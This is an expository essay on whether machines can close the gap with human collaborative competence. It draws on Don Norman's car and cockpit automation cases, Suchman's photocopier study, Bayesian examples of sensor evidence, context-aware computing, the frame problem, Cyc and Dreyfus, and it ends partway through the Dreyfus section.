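# Is the gap between human and machine competence fundamental, or can more sensors and logic close it?

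## The claim of a mismatch, and what "fundamental" can mean

Human–machine collaboration is work in which a person and a machine share a task and each has to adjust to what the other does. Using a washing machine hardly requires it, because the person loads the drum, presses a button and walks away. Driving with a driver-assistance system does require it, as does flying with an autopilot or practising law with an AI assistant that drafts contracts. The abilities involved range from simple ones, such as noticing that the driver has looked away, to subtler ones, such as coping when events depart from the plan, building a shared understanding of the situation, working out what the other party wants and believes, and responding well to what they feel. Adults do most of this without thinking about it. Machines have mostly done it badly, and researchers disagree about why. Some consider the shortfall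 a hard engineering problem that better sensors and better reasoning will gradually reduce, while others call it fundamental.

The cognitive scientist Don Norman belonged, at least for a time, to the second group. He trained as an engineer before turning to psychology, worked at Apple, and wrote *The Design of Everyday Things*, a book about why people struggle with taps and light switches. In 2006 and 2007 he argued that machines cannot truly collaborate with people, and that engineers who keep adding sensors and rules have misunderstood the problem. Much of the disagreement depends on what "fundamental" means.

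### The car on the exit ramp

In *Cautious Cars, Cranky Kitchens, Demanding Devices*, a university lecture of 1 March 2006, Norman told a story about a friend he called Jim. (Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, with only automatic correction, so the argument is more reliable than the exact wording.) Jim's car had adaptive cruise control, which holds a speed the driver has set and uses radar to slow the car when a slower vehicle is in front. He had been crawling along a crowded motorway near San Diego long enough to forget that the system was on. When he took his exit, the ramp was clear, so the radar detected nothing ahead and the car accelerated towards motorway speed.

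Norman had told this story to engineers from several car companies, and he reported much the same two responses each time. First they blamed the driver, who should have switched the system off before he left the motorway. Norman answered that people predictably forget, and that the dashboard gave Jim no help, since the cruise-control light in such cars shows that the system is armed, not whether it is controlling the speed at that moment. The engineers then suggested that the navigation system, which cars with adaptive cruise control also have, could detect the exit and slow the car down. Norman doubted that navigation systems register exits reliably, but his bigger objection was that something unexpected will always happen next, and the system will have no response to it because nobody expected it. He had seen the same pattern with designers of "smart" homes. The house fails to do what its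 occupants want because of X, the designers fix X, and then it fails because of Y.

Norman makes two complaints here and tends to treat them as one. The first is that the list of repairs never ends, and the second is that even a very long list would not give the driver anyone to talk to.

### Two monologues

Norman illustrated his second complaint with a different drive. He is enjoying a winding mountain road when he notices that his wife is tense, with her feet jammed against the floor. He tells her it's all right, he knows what he is doing. On another day, on the same road, the car straightens his seat, tightens the seat belts and beeps, and he slows down. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relations with technology at MIT, heard the story and asked why he trusted his car more than his wife. Norman replied that trust had nothing to do with it. He could ask his wife what worried her, reassure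 her, or change how he drove, but with the car he could only obey. His complaint was that people and machines send each other commands and signals, which amounts to two monologues rather than a dialogue. He made the same complaint about navigation systems. He could choose the fast route or the scenic one, but he could not explain that he wanted scenery for the first half and no motorways once the rush hour began.

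Dialogue, on this account, needs *common ground*: the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners share and know they share. Two colleagues may each know that a meeting has moved to three o'clock, but until each knows that the other knows, one of them will probably send a message to check. Psychologists call this checking, updating and repairing of common ground *grounding*. In the lecture, Norman said that people and machines have no common ground. In his 2007 book, *The Design of Future Things*, he went further and called it impossible, according to passages from the first chapter reproduced in Experientia's earlier blog post, *Donald Norman on the design of future things*. He wrote that people and machines "cannot share the same history, the same sort of family upbringing", or the same dealings with other people. Without common ground, he argued, we have to give up the hope of machines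 as team players. He still thought people and machines could cooperate usefully in another way, closer to how people work with animals.

A number of engineers and psychologists were pursuing that hope in their research. They were trying to make automation a better "team player" by improving how it communicates, coordinates and shares assumptions with its operators. Norman told his audience that this work missed the point because it assumed that enough improvement would solve the problem. He had been arguing about this with David Woods of Ohio State University, an advocate of the team-player approach whom he admired. Woods eventually asked him, in exasperation, whether he held a "fundamental asymmetry hypothesis". Norman said yes, explaining that people have a class of knowledge that we do not know how to put into machines. This is Norman's account, and Woods might describe the exchange differently.

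Norman's claim of a mismatch concerns machines that pass control back and forth with a person, and it is compatible with optimism about full automation. In *The Design of Future Things*, the abstract of a 2007 keynote to researchers on driving, he called full automation of the car probably inevitable and expected it to save lives. In Ergoweb's *New Book Probes the Machine*, an interview from August 2007, he guessed it would take a hundred years. A car that drove itself perfectly with nobody at the wheel would not count against his claim, whenever it arrived. Times Higher Education's *The Design of Future Things* (2008), a review of the book, gives the same reading. Machines that work alone are fine, and so are tools that leave the person in charge, but semi-autonomous systems cause trouble because they have to coordinate with a person whose experience and goals they don't share.

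### From missing feedback to missing common ground

Seventeen years before the lecture, Norman had drawn a different conclusion from very similar cases. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, a Royal Society paper printed in 1990, Norman (1989) argued that automation was not to blame for the accidents people attributed to it. In 1985, one engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot corrected for the pull to the right until it could correct no further. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. On another flight, the autopilot held the aircraft level while fuel poured out of a wing. The flight engineer happened to notice that a tank he was not drawing from was emptying. The captain saw that the control wheel was turned to one side only after the engineer mentioned the tank.

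Norman's remaining case involved no automation. A commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated, perhaps from a heart attack, on the approach to landing. The first officer called out that they were too low and got no answer, which did not alarm him because this captain hardly ever answered. Norman concluded that the problem was silence, whether from a human or a machine. He asked readers to imagine a captain who hands control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. As the engine fades, the first officer would mention having to keep correcting and wonder aloud why, while the autopilot would make the same corrections without comment.

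The paper gives reason to doubt that more signals would have been enough. The information was already in the cockpit, because the autopilot physically turns the wheel in front of the pilots. When Norman took part in an informal rerun of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, the second officer again failed to notice the wheel turning, although he had read the report of the original incident. One informal session proves little by itself, but it suggests that a signal can be in plain view without becoming shared knowledge among the crew.

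Norman granted that any competent programmer could write a monitor for rising correction, or for a fuel tank that empties when it shouldn't. The difficulty was the next problem, in a different system with a slightly different anomaly: "We do not know how to solve the general condition." He blamed automation that was intelligent enough to take over routine work but not enough to handle abnormal events or communicate sensibly about them. He thought it should become either less intelligent or more so. In 1989, then, he saw the gap as a lack of knowledge, and more machine intelligence was one reasonable way to close it. The engineers of 2006 were, in a sense, following this earlier advice.

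In the late 1990s Norman moved the emphasis from missing feedback to a difference in kind. *Being Analog*, a chapter of his book *The Invisible Computer*, describes a "horrible mismatch" between what machines require and what people are good at. Ask someone how many animals of each type Moses took on the Ark, and many will answer two, though the Ark was Noah's. Norman treats this as a strength, because people listen for what a speaker means, and in ordinary life a speaker who says Moses there means Noah. He describes people as "compliant" and tolerant of ambiguity, and machines as rigid and intolerant of it. Asked whether we could build machines as flexible as people, he wrote "Not today." He also accepted that machines may well be digital on the inside, and saw the problem in how they interact with the user. The essay therefore leaves room for a machine that runs on binary logic and can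 still handle a slip of the tongue. But it recommends that we stop trying to make computers resemble people and value the difference, as we do with a calculator, which is useful because it does not work like a brain.

Norman's 2005 column in the magazine *Interactions*, *There's an Automobile in HCI's Future* (HCI is human-computer interaction), applies the argument about cockpits to cars. Halfway automation, he wrote, takes control when conditions are easy and gives it up when they get hard. A flight crew may then have minutes to respond, but a driver perhaps a second. At a car company's laboratory in Japan, he realised that adaptive cruise control, lane control and automatic toll payment would together let a driver sleep for hours on the motorway. The researchers had developed these systems but were surprised when he pointed out their combined effect.

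The cases hardly change between 1989 and 2007, but the verdict changes a good deal, from "we do not know how" to "impossible". The lecture adds no experiment, only more accidents and an argument about what conversation requires, which Norman takes from psycholinguistics, the study of how people produce and understand language. The stronger verdict depends almost entirely on that argument.

### The case for the engineers

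The engineers in Norman's stories have a better reply than the ones he gives them, because each failure he describes can be traced to something engineers could supply. Jim's car lacked a signal (this is an exit ramp) and an inference (a driver who leaves the motorway wants to slow down). The 747 lacked a monitor for rising correction. The lecture's most elaborate case is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground off Nantucket after its satellite antenna came loose. The navigation system fell back on estimating its position from speed and heading, and some thirty hours later the ship was about 17 miles off course. The display still showed the position with a precision of about 60 feet, and only two small, easily missed letters marked the change of method. Norman himself proposes an obvious fix for this design fault, which is to drop decimal places as the estimate gets worse. That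 does not seem different in kind from making a car's navigation system detect exits.

Another unexpected case will always follow, but human drivers and pilots also meet situations nobody prepared them for, and some respond badly. Engineers want to know whether the surprises become rarer and less harmful. In aviation they had, as Norman noted in a 1989 paper that accident rates fell as automation spread and that observers usually credited the automation. On this view, "it failed because of X, so we fixed X" is a fair description of how most technology became safe.

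The engineers can also dispute the inference from "unexpected" to "no response", which holds only if the designer has written every response in advance. Norman believed this was true of the machines of his day. Near the end of the lecture he says that the intelligence lies in the designer, who tries to imagine everything that might happen and arranges for it beforehand, and that this is doomed to fail. This is a strong criticism of hand-written rules, but it doesn't apply to a machine that could work out a sensible response to a case nobody had listed.

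Norman's side can still argue that a repair that nearly always works teaches people to stop checking, which leaves them less ready for the rare failure. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* had used their navigation system for about five years without trouble and had reasonably come to rely on it. Similarly, if Jim's navigation system slowed the car at every exit for three years, he would be in a worse position on the day the map was out of date. Machines can fail less often while driver and machine together get no better at handling the failures that remain. This argument is about joint performance, and it doesn't depend on the gap being impossible to close.

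### Four things "fundamental" might mean

A gap could be fundamental because no possible machine could close it, which would make it an *in-principle limit*. For example, no flat map of the whole world can keep every distance in proportion, however well it is printed. Establishing such a limit requires an argument that covers machines nobody has built yet, so a record of past failures is not enough, however long it is, while one working example would refute the claim.

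A *method limit* is narrower. It means that one approach, such as adding more sensors and hand-written rules, cannot close the gap, but another might. A traveller who keeps adding pages to a phrasebook will never be able to hold a conversation with it, because sooner or later the other person will say something that is not in the book. The traveller could hold one by learning the language instead. People using the failing approach find the two limits hard to tell apart, because each addition looks like progress even though it will never close the gap.

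With a *constitutive limit*, the gap remains even if the machine behaves perfectly, because the machine lacks something that behaviour does not supply, such as feeling or a shared life. A jeweller can copy a grandmother's wedding ring down to the last scratch, but the copy is still not the ring she wore. Whether that matters depends on what someone wants a ring for, and inspecting the two rings more closely won't settle it. Likewise, no performance test can show that a machine has no constitutive limit.

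The fourth possibility is a *relational limit*, which lies in the human-machine pair, for instance in how people treat a partner they know to be a machine. A supply teacher may explain fractions as well as the regular teacher but get half the attention because the class decided beforehand that supply teachers matter less. Training the teacher further would do little to change this. A researcher could detect such a limit by holding the performance fixed and changing only what people believe about who is performing.

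An engineer might tell Norman that her new car handles exit ramps, roadworks and many situations nobody wrote a rule for, and that this proves the gap was never fundamental. If Norman meant that hand-written responses would never be enough, the two claims are compatible, because he was asserting a method limit and she was denying an in-principle limit. If he meant that the car has no upbringing and no life in common with its driver, neither her demonstration nor a better one would bear on his claim. In both cases, they could argue without disagreeing about any fact.

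Norman's words support more than one reading. In the lecture, after an example about chess programs that cannot adapt to a smaller board, he calls the lack of generality fundamental and immediately explains that we do not know enough and that it will be a long time. That describes the state of the art, as does his gloss on the asymmetry hypothesis, which refers to knowledge we do not know how to put into machines. But he also draws a conclusion: if real communication with machines is fundamentally out of reach, "then let's not try." Advice that strong would normally need an in-principle limit, because a method limit is a reason to change the method. The best defence of the advice is that engineers designing a car for sale next year can use only what is known now, so a limit that will last a long time affects them in much the same way as a permanent one.

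The passages from the book are different, because a machine cannot have had a childhood in a human family. If common ground requires one, the limit is as firm as any. But two colleagues who grew up on different continents didn't share a family upbringing or a history either. *Being Analog* rightly observes that people from different cultures often clash even when they speak the same language, but they also fly aircraft together. A shared past probably makes common ground easier to build, but it can't be strictly necessary for all of the common ground that joint work needs. We would have to test how much of that a machine can build with a stranger.

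### What Norman said later

Ten years after the book, Norman was recommending the teamwork he had told the team-player researchers to give up, or at least something with the same name. In *Design, business models, and human-technology teamwork*, Norman (2017) urged designers to think less about interfaces and more about "human-machine teamwork", and to treat intelligent tools as collaborators. In *People-Centered (Not Tech-Driven) Design*, Norman (2018) hoped that people and technology would be partners who do better together than either could alone. The reversal may be smaller than the vocabulary suggests. His main example in 2017 is design software that takes a designer's goals and constraints, generates many candidate shapes, and lets the designer encourage some and discourage others, a sensible division of labour that requires very little common ground.

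The larger change came with the *large language model*, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language, which is the basis of current AI assistants. In the Product Powwow podcast episode *Don Norman* (2024), Norman said that people can now, for the first time, work with a machine by conversation, telling it when its answer isn't what they meant and getting another. He had asked one to cut a graduation speech to fifteen minutes. It dropped parts he cared about, and he dealt with that much as he would have with a human assistant's draft. This is nearly what he could not do with his navigation system in 2006. He still held that such systems have "no understanding" because they choose each next word by what usually follows in human writing. That describes how they produce words but leaves open what they have to work out to choose them well.

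Norman goes further in *Imagination Power*, an Imminent interview on generative AI. He expects AI systems in robot bodies to become capable of everything people do, and says they will be collaborators, not tools. He says they lack emotions, "although they can frame them". The main limit he claims has therefore changed since the lecture, from a method limit (knowledge that nobody knew how to put into a machine) to a constitutive one (feelings that a machine does not have, whatever it does).

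That shift means we must specify which human ability is in question, and the scene on the mountain road involves several. When Norman infers that his wife thinks he is taking the bends too fast and wants him to slow down, he is using *theory of mind*, the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend, and to predict their actions from it. Recognising from her jammed feet that she is afraid is *cognitive empathy*. If his stomach tightens too, he is feeling some of what she feels, which is *affective empathy*. If he slows down because he minds that she is frightened, he shows *empathic concern*, or care for her welfare. A car with a camera might plausibly manage the first two. A constitutive limit, if there is one, would apply to the other two, because both consist partly in feeling or caring about something.

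The same scene hints at the relational limit. Turkle asked Norman why he gave way to the car but argued with his wife, and he explained that the car gave him no way to answer back. A car that could discuss the bend with him would test that explanation. If he still responded differently to the car's warnings than to his wife's, the cause would have to lie in what he takes a car to be.

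## What more sensors can and cannot reveal about a person

The engineers' proposal that Jim's navigation system should recognise the exit ramp requires inference as well as a sensor. A satellite receiver measures the car's position, but it can't detect that the driver means to leave the motorway, let alone that he has forgotten about the cruise control. The car has to infer those things from whatever tends to accompany them, such as a position close to the ramp or a flashing indicator. Any device that tries to sense what is in somebody's head measures a *correlate*, something that tends to occur together with the hidden state, and software estimates the state from it.

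Another sensor measures something else that correlates with a person's hidden state. How much the measurement helps depends on how much it differs between when that state is present and when it is absent. We can calculate how much it helps in a case as simple as an exit ramp.

### An exit ramp in numbers

Bayes' rule updates the odds that a driver will exit when a signal arrives. It multiplies the odds before the signal by how often drivers who exit produce it, divided by how often drivers who stay on produce it.

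odds after the signal = odds before × P(signal | exit) / P(signal | no exit)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of drivers in the slow lane take the next exit, so the starting odds are 1 to 9. The car's map match, which assigns the satellite position to a particular road, is right 95% of the time, both for drivers who exit and for drivers who don't. It is therefore 19 times as likely to report an exit for a driver who exits as for one who doesn't (95% against 5%). When it reports an exit, the odds become 19 to 9, a probability of about 68%. The probability isn't higher because drivers who stay on are nine times as common, so even a small error rate among them produces many false reports.

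Now let the car use the indicator as well. Suppose 75% of exiting drivers indicate, and so do 5% of the others, perhaps because they are about to change lanes. If the indicator is on, we multiply the odds by another 15 and the probability rises to about 97%. If it is off, we multiply by 25/95 and the probability falls to about 36%. For 20,000 drivers, the numbers come out like this:

| Map match | Indicator | Drivers who exit | Drivers who stay on | Probability of exit |
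|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | On | 1,425 | 45 | 97% |
| Exit | Off | 475 | 855 | 36% |
| No exit | On | 75 | 855 | 8% |
| No exit | Off | 25 | 16,245 | under 1% |

Suppose the car slows down whenever an exit is more likely than not. With the map match alone, it fails to slow for 100 exiting drivers and needlessly slows 900 others. With the indicator added, it needlessly slows only 45 but fails to slow for 575 exiting drivers. Total errors fall from 1,000 to 620, so the engineers can fairly report an improvement. But the driver who forgets to indicate is worse off, because the map match alone would have slowed his car. A driver who has forgotten that his cruise control is on may well forget to indicate too.

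This is consistent with a standard result in decision theory, that free extra evidence never worsens an ideal reasoner's average outcome. The average is taken over all drivers, so individual drivers can still be worse off. The result also holds when some errors count as worse than others. If missing an exit is more than 1.8 times as bad as slowing for no reason (855 divided by 475), the best policy is to slow whenever the map match reports an exit, whether or not the indicator is on. It is not obvious that missing an exit is that much worse, since a car that brakes unexpectedly on a motorway may get hit from behind.

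A real system can do worse than an ideal reasoner because its probabilities may be wrong. We multiplied the two ratios on the assumption that the signals are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once we know whether the driver is exiting, the indicator gives no further information about what the map match will report. Suppose an engineer adds a second map match that relies on the same satellite receiver and always makes the same mistakes. It adds no information, so the right answer is still 68%. Software that treats it as independent will multiply by 19 again and arrive at 98%, which makes the car overconfident.

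If two intentions produce a signal equally often, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however many sensors of that kind the car has. On a drive like Jim's, a driver who is knowingly relying on cruise control and one who has forgotten it may both sit with their feet off the pedals, looking ahead. A different sensor would help if it measured something that differs between the two drivers. If a driver hasn't yet decided whether to take the exit, there may be no intention to detect.

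The indicator is unusual among these signals because the driver uses it to tell others what he is going to do. In the 2006 lecture, Norman described it as a car and driver together signalling an intention to other cars and drivers. He added that drivers also send false signals, for example by tapping the brake pedal to scare off someone following too closely. The indicator is informative in the invented example largely because drivers choose to use it truthfully.

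### The photocopier study

Users of a large Xerox photocopier had complained that it was too complicated. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (1985) studied an "expert help system" that Xerox had attached to the copier to teach people how to use it. Users answered questions on a display about whether the original was bound, how many copies they wanted, and whether to print on both sides. The program matched their answers to a plan and displayed the instructions one step at a time. It could detect what users selected on the display and certain changes in the copier, such as a cover closing or paper arriving in the document feeder. When it detected the change it expected, it treated the step as done and moved on.

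Suchman filmed people who had never used the machine, often in pairs, because two people who share a job tell each other what they think is going on. She then transcribed each session in four columns: the users' actions that the machine could not detect, the actions it could detect, what the machine displayed or did, and the designer's reason for it. Almost everything she used to understand the users' behaviour, including their conversation, was in the first column. She compared the machine's access to the users' actions to looking through a keyhole.

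The program could often give a suitable instruction from what its sensors detected. One pair had copied a page from a bound journal, realised that it was larger than standard paper, and started again with the reduction feature. The program worked backwards from the last step, found the cover closed, and skipped to the instruction to press Start. This looked like a sensible response to people who had already placed their document on the glass, but the program had no record of what they had done before, and no sensor could detect whether a document was there.

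The same reliance on a few sensors caused trouble when two users wanted four copies of an unbound document with several pages. The instructions on the display were to put all the pages in the feeder. They put in only the first, apparently because older copiers took one page at a time. The sensor detected paper in the feeder, the program offered the Start button, and the machine made four copies of page one. "So it made four of the first?" one of them asked. Anyone who knew the copier would have caught the mistake at that remark. But the display showed only that the copies had been made, which she took as confirmation, so she replaced the first page with the second. The program registered this as paper left in the feeder at the end of a job, and the display kept showing the instruction to remove the originals. She waited for the machine to continue, which it would not do until she emptied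 the feeder.

Suchman calls this a "garden path", because a wrong action produces the expected signal and passes for the right one. Someone loading a one-page document and someone loading the first page of three produce the same signal, so the ratio used in the exit-ramp example is 1 here.

She also describes the opposite case, a "false alarm". Two users had asked for five copies of a bound document, a job for which the copier first makes a single unbound master copy. When one sheet came out, they concluded that something had gone wrong and spent some time trying to fix it. Better sensors inside the copier would not have helped, because the copier was working correctly. The users' expectation was wrong, and the only evidence of that was in their conversation.

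Suchman accepts that sensors can fix particular failures. In a footnote, she grants that one could easily imagine a test for the missing pages, such as checking whether the feeder holds more than one. She says her basic point still holds, because observers learn what users intend from their talk, and a test is a substitute for listening to them. She adds that some versions of the problem will suit testing better than others.

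Suchman's reasons for doubting a general solution go beyond the copier. She argues that any behaviour is open to indefinitely many accounts of what the person meant by it. She also considers it intractable to settle in advance what an instruction will mean in every situation where someone tries to follow it. Looking back in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, she said that the copier's system had very little access to what people were doing and wrongly assumed that they were carrying out a plan.

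This is a method limit, in the sense of the previous section, and the study supports it well within its scope. It shows in detail how a design that maps a few detectable changes onto a fixed plan goes wrong, and why its users can't tell. Suchman chose beginners and tasks that she knew caused problems, so the study doesn't show how often such a design goes wrong or whether experienced users would have had the same trouble.

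### Adding context

Many designers read Suchman's work as a reason to give machines more information about their surroundings. They called the result *context-aware computing*, meaning systems that sense the setting they are used in and adjust to it. A phone might silence itself when its owner's calendar shows a meeting and the microphone picks up several voices. Definitions of context grew to cover location, time, lighting, noise and nearby people, and one from 1994 included whether the user was with a manager or a co-worker.

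The computer scientist Paul Dourish argues in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context* that this response misses the criticism it was meant to answer. He rejects four assumptions behind it: that context is information software can store, that designers can list in advance what belongs to it, that the list stays the same from one occasion to the next, and that context is separate from the activity that goes on inside it. Suppose two people are discussing a book in a café. The café is just background until one of them remarks that it is too public a place for this conversation, which makes their location the topic. A sensor could have reported that location all along, and its readings would not have changed when the remark made it relevant.

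A phone that silences itself during meetings can detect a meeting correctly and still be wrong to stay silent. A nurse in a meeting may be waiting for a call from her daughter's school, which matters much more to her than the meeting. An engineer could add the school's number to a list of exceptions, but the next important call may come from somewhere else. More sensors would supply more facts about the setting, but the engineer would still need a way to determine which of them matter at a given moment.

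Dourish offers an argument but no experiment. He makes a good case that a fixed list of variables will leave out something that turns out to matter. His further claim, that context is the wrong kind of thing to represent this way because people produce it as they act, seems weaker. After the remark in the café, anyone at the table could write down that the location now matters. A machine could in principle update its record too, but it would have to follow the conversation, which is much harder than recording where the café is.

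A designer can make a house predict what people need or help them tell one another, and Norman's lecture gives an example of each. Mike Mozer, a researcher at the University of Colorado, had wired his home with five miles of cable and a neural network that learned his habits and predicted what he would do next. When he worked late, he knew the house was already heating itself for his return, and he felt he had better get home. Norman doubted that this would suit anyone else, and noted that Mozer lived alone. He preferred a display that Abigail Sellen's group at Microsoft Research in Cambridge had designed for families, which made no predictions. Someone at the station could send it a message asking for a lift, and whoever set off to collect them would write on it that they had gone.

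### Faces, voices and drivers' eyes

Some designers also tried to make machines sense feelings. Norman reported visiting smart-home laboratories in several countries whose lights and music were supposed to follow the occupant's mood. The idea seems natural because people use faces and voices to judge how somebody feels. As with the exit ramp, its success depends on how often a feeling produces a given expression and how often something else produces that expression.

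In their 2019 review of the evidence on faces, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But people express the same emotion in very different ways across cultures, across situations, and even within a single situation, and similar facial movements can accompany different emotions. A furious person may keep a still face, and someone doing mental arithmetic may scowl. The review predates current recognition systems, so it doesn't measure their performance, but it does describe the signal that any of them gets from a face.

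A *multimodal* system uses other signals along with the face, such as tone of voice, words, or heart rate. This ought to help when the signals fail for different reasons, for instance when a beard hides the mouth but the voice is clear. It helps less when one cause affects several signals. A frightened passenger who doesn't want to offend the driver will try to control both her face and her voice. Her heart rate may reveal her fear, but it might also rise because she is enjoying the ride.

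To score such a system, researchers must first decide what counts as the right answer. If actors performed the clips, the right answer may be the emotion the director asked for, which they tried to make easy to see. If viewers labelled clips of ordinary people, a high score means the system agrees with those viewers, so it will reproduce their mistakes too. Researchers can instead ask the people in the clips what they felt, which is more direct but depends on their candour and on how well they know their own feelings. A score of 90% would mean something different in each case, and none of these scores would show by itself that the system can tell what Norman's wife feels on a mountain road.

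Driver monitoring is easier in one respect, because some of what it measures is dangerous whatever the driver is thinking. Norman described an early version in a Lexus, with a camera near the steering wheel. If the driver was not facing ahead and a collision looked possible, the car warned the driver with a light and a buzzer. If the driver still did not respond, it escalated the warnings and finally braked. Norman noted that the camera could detect only the direction of the head, and he thought that even the direction of the eyes would not reveal what the driver was doing. He imagined the car testifying in court that the defendant had been looking to his right the whole time, though the defendant might have been checking for a cyclist.

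Cameras that track the driver's gaze and eyelids remove part of this uncertainty. A driver whose eyes have been closed for three seconds needs a warning, and the car doesn't have to know why. Attention is harder to detect, because a driver can look straight at the road while thinking about an argument with his brother, and miss the brake lights ahead. Like the indicator, gaze only correlates with the driver's state of mind.

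Whether an alarm is likely to be correct also depends on the base rate, which here is how often drivers are drowsy. Suppose a drowsiness detector gives the right answer 95% of the time for both drowsy and alert drivers (again, an invented figure). If half the clips in a laboratory test show drowsy drivers, 95% of its alarms will be correct. On the road, where drivers may be drowsy only 1% of the time, about 16% of its alarms would be correct. Drivers who hear five false alarms for every real one may well start ignoring them. We can therefore learn little from an accuracy figure for driver monitoring unless we also know how common drowsiness was in the test.

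### People work from partial cues too

An engineer could accept all of this and reply that people can't observe another person's intention directly either. Norman inferred his wife's fear from her posture, and he could have been wrong. If people manage on indirect evidence, the fact that sensors supply nothing more does not establish a fundamental difference between people and machines.

Suchman largely agrees about people. She holds that we never know for certain the intent behind an action, and that we get along because we can notice and deal with misunderstandings. She also retells an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel that suggests people are rather unreliable at judging what others mean. Students put yes-or-no questions about their personal problems to someone they took to be a counsellor in another room. The answers were random, but the students found coherent advice in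 them, and when two answers conflicted, they supposed that the counsellor had changed his mind or had some deeper purpose. The copier's users did something similar. One pair, stuck in a loop of repeated instructions, decided that the machine must have noticed that their document was in the wrong position on the glass, which it had no way of detecting.

So a machine doesn't have to read minds perfectly to match a person, and the engineer's reply shows that we can't infer an in-principle limit just from the fact that sensors report only correlates. But the reply leaves out an advantage people have, which is that they can ask for more cues when they have too few. One pair in the copier study did very well with the same instructions that others failed to follow, because one woman read them aloud in pieces while watching her partner struggle with a latch. She repeated a phrase when needed and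 asked, "Got that?"

Julie Burke's 1982 doctoral thesis, which Suchman summarises, compared people teaching an apprentice to assemble a toy water pump face to face, by telephone, by audio tape and in writing. Over the telephone, the instructors could not see the apprentice's hands, so they relied on spoken confirmations and on hearing the apprentice repeat the instructions. On tape and on paper they could get no response, and they tended to over-explain, apparently to head off every difficulty. Whether the apprentice could respond mattered more than whether the instructions were spoken or written. This is only one thesis about one toy, but it suggests that losing a way to observe someone may do less harm than losing the chance to check with them.

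The copier could probably have improved most by using its users' speech, since they said aloud nearly everything the program needed. A present-day AI assistant with a microphone could take in their question about four copies of the first page, along with the instruction on the display and the state of the feeder. With roughly the information a knowledgeable bystander would have had, it would probably catch the mistake. If it did, that would show that a machine can in principle detect such a misunderstanding. Suchman's objection to the original design would still hold, because the improvement would come from the users' own words and not from a separate sensor for every possible error.

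Asking is harder in a car, because the driver may have little time to answer. Norman also described a Japanese navigation system that talked so continuously that nobody in the car listened to it any more. A car that asked every driver about every exit would soon be as easy to ignore. But it could use its sensors to decide when a question is worth the interruption. In the invented example, it could ask only when the map match reports an exit and the indicator is off. It would then ask 1,330 of the 20,000 drivers, or about one in fifteen, including most of the forgetful ones.

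## Whether better rules and reasoning can handle the unexpected

In the exit-ramp example, the car could ask the driver a question whenever map matching showed it taking an exit with the indicator off. Somebody has to write that rule, and it covers only exits. If roadworks send all the motorway traffic down one ramp and back up the next, every car with the rule will ask its driver the same pointless question. Norman's objection to such rules doesn't apply to a machine that can work out a response nobody prepared, so the question is whether anyone can build one.

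### A house that closes its own windows

A smart house might follow the rule "if it rains, close the windows". This works until someone varnishes the bedroom floor and needs the fumes to escape. The designer can add an exception for varnishing, but that exception needs another for storms that would soak the floor. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, called this the *qualification problem*: however many conditions we attach to an action, we can think of another circumstance in which it would go wrong.

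In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty, the *frame problem*. A program that reasons in formal logic can use only what follows from the statements it contains. If it contains only the statement that closing the kitchen window makes the window closed, it can't conclude that the fridge is still running, because nothing in that statement rules out that closing the window switches off the fridge. The designer would have to add that closing the window doesn't affect the fridge, the oven or the colour of the walls. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that could mean close to 100,000 such statements.

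Logicians largely solved this version of the problem. In 1991, Raymond Reiter showed how to write one rule for each fact, which lists whatever can change it:

fact holds afterwards = action makes it true, or (it held before and action does not make it false)

With rules such as "the fridge stays on unless someone switches it off or the power fails", the house needs about 1,000 rules instead of 100,000. But someone still has to list everything that can make each fact true or false. The house will infer that closing the window makes the bedroom unsafe to sleep in only if a designer thought of fumes.

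Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor used "frame problem" for a broader problem that Reiter's method doesn't address. A system that knows a million things has to find the few that matter at the moment. If it checks them all, it will be too late to respond to the rain. If it follows a rule for skipping the irrelevant ones, it first has to identify which ones are irrelevant. Dourish made a similar point about context, and here it applies even to a house that already has every fact it needs.

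People don't solve the frame problem perfectly either, but they do well enough without going through everything they know, so some way of doing it exists. The problem is therefore evidence against one design, which stores explicit facts and searches them for relevance, but it doesn't show that every machine must have that design.

### Forty years of writing down common sense

In the lecture, Norman called common-sense knowledge something like the holy grail of artificial intelligence. The most determined attempt to give it to a machine was Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat started in Texas in 1984. His staff wrote down, in a logical language, facts too obvious to tell an adult, such as that people stop buying things once they die. They sorted the statements into contexts, because many are true only in some settings. Vampires don't exist, for example, but they do in *Dracula*. Lenat hoped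 that with enough of these statements, the system could learn the rest by reading books on its own.

In 1986, Douglas Lenat estimated that Cyc, his project to encode common sense in logical rules, would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project puts the actual total at around 30 million statements and 2,000 person-years. Cyc found some commercial uses but never reached the stage where it would learn mostly by itself.

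We would expect an overrun of that size if Norman is right, but Cyc is only one project, and Lenat could always say that it needed more knowledge. In 2023, he and the psychologist Gary Marcus also made a reasonable case for the approach, arguing that a system that reasons in explicit steps can show where its answer came from, which language models often can't do. Large language models are stronger evidence against hand-written common sense as the *only* route, because they now answer many everyday questions of the kind Cyc was built for, although nobody entered the answers as rules.

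### Dreyfus and skill without rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, had predicted this trouble well before Cyc. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that human skill mostly doesn't come from following rules, even unconsciously. He and his brother Stuart later illustrated this with learning to drive. A beginner who follows an instructor's rule to change gear at a certain speed stalls on hills. An experienced driver changes gear by the sound and feel of the engine, and may be unable to say at what speed.

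A driver who can't state a rule might still be following one, so Dreyfus also argues that a rule can't determine how it should be applied. "Slow down when the road is slippery" requires the driver to judge what counts as slippery, and a rule for that judgement would need judgement too. At some point, the driver has to rely on something other than rules. Dreyfus thought people can do this because they have bodies and needs and have grown up in a culture, so some things already stand out to them as mattering. A computer with a store of neutral facts has nothing equivalent, and adding more facts won't provide it.

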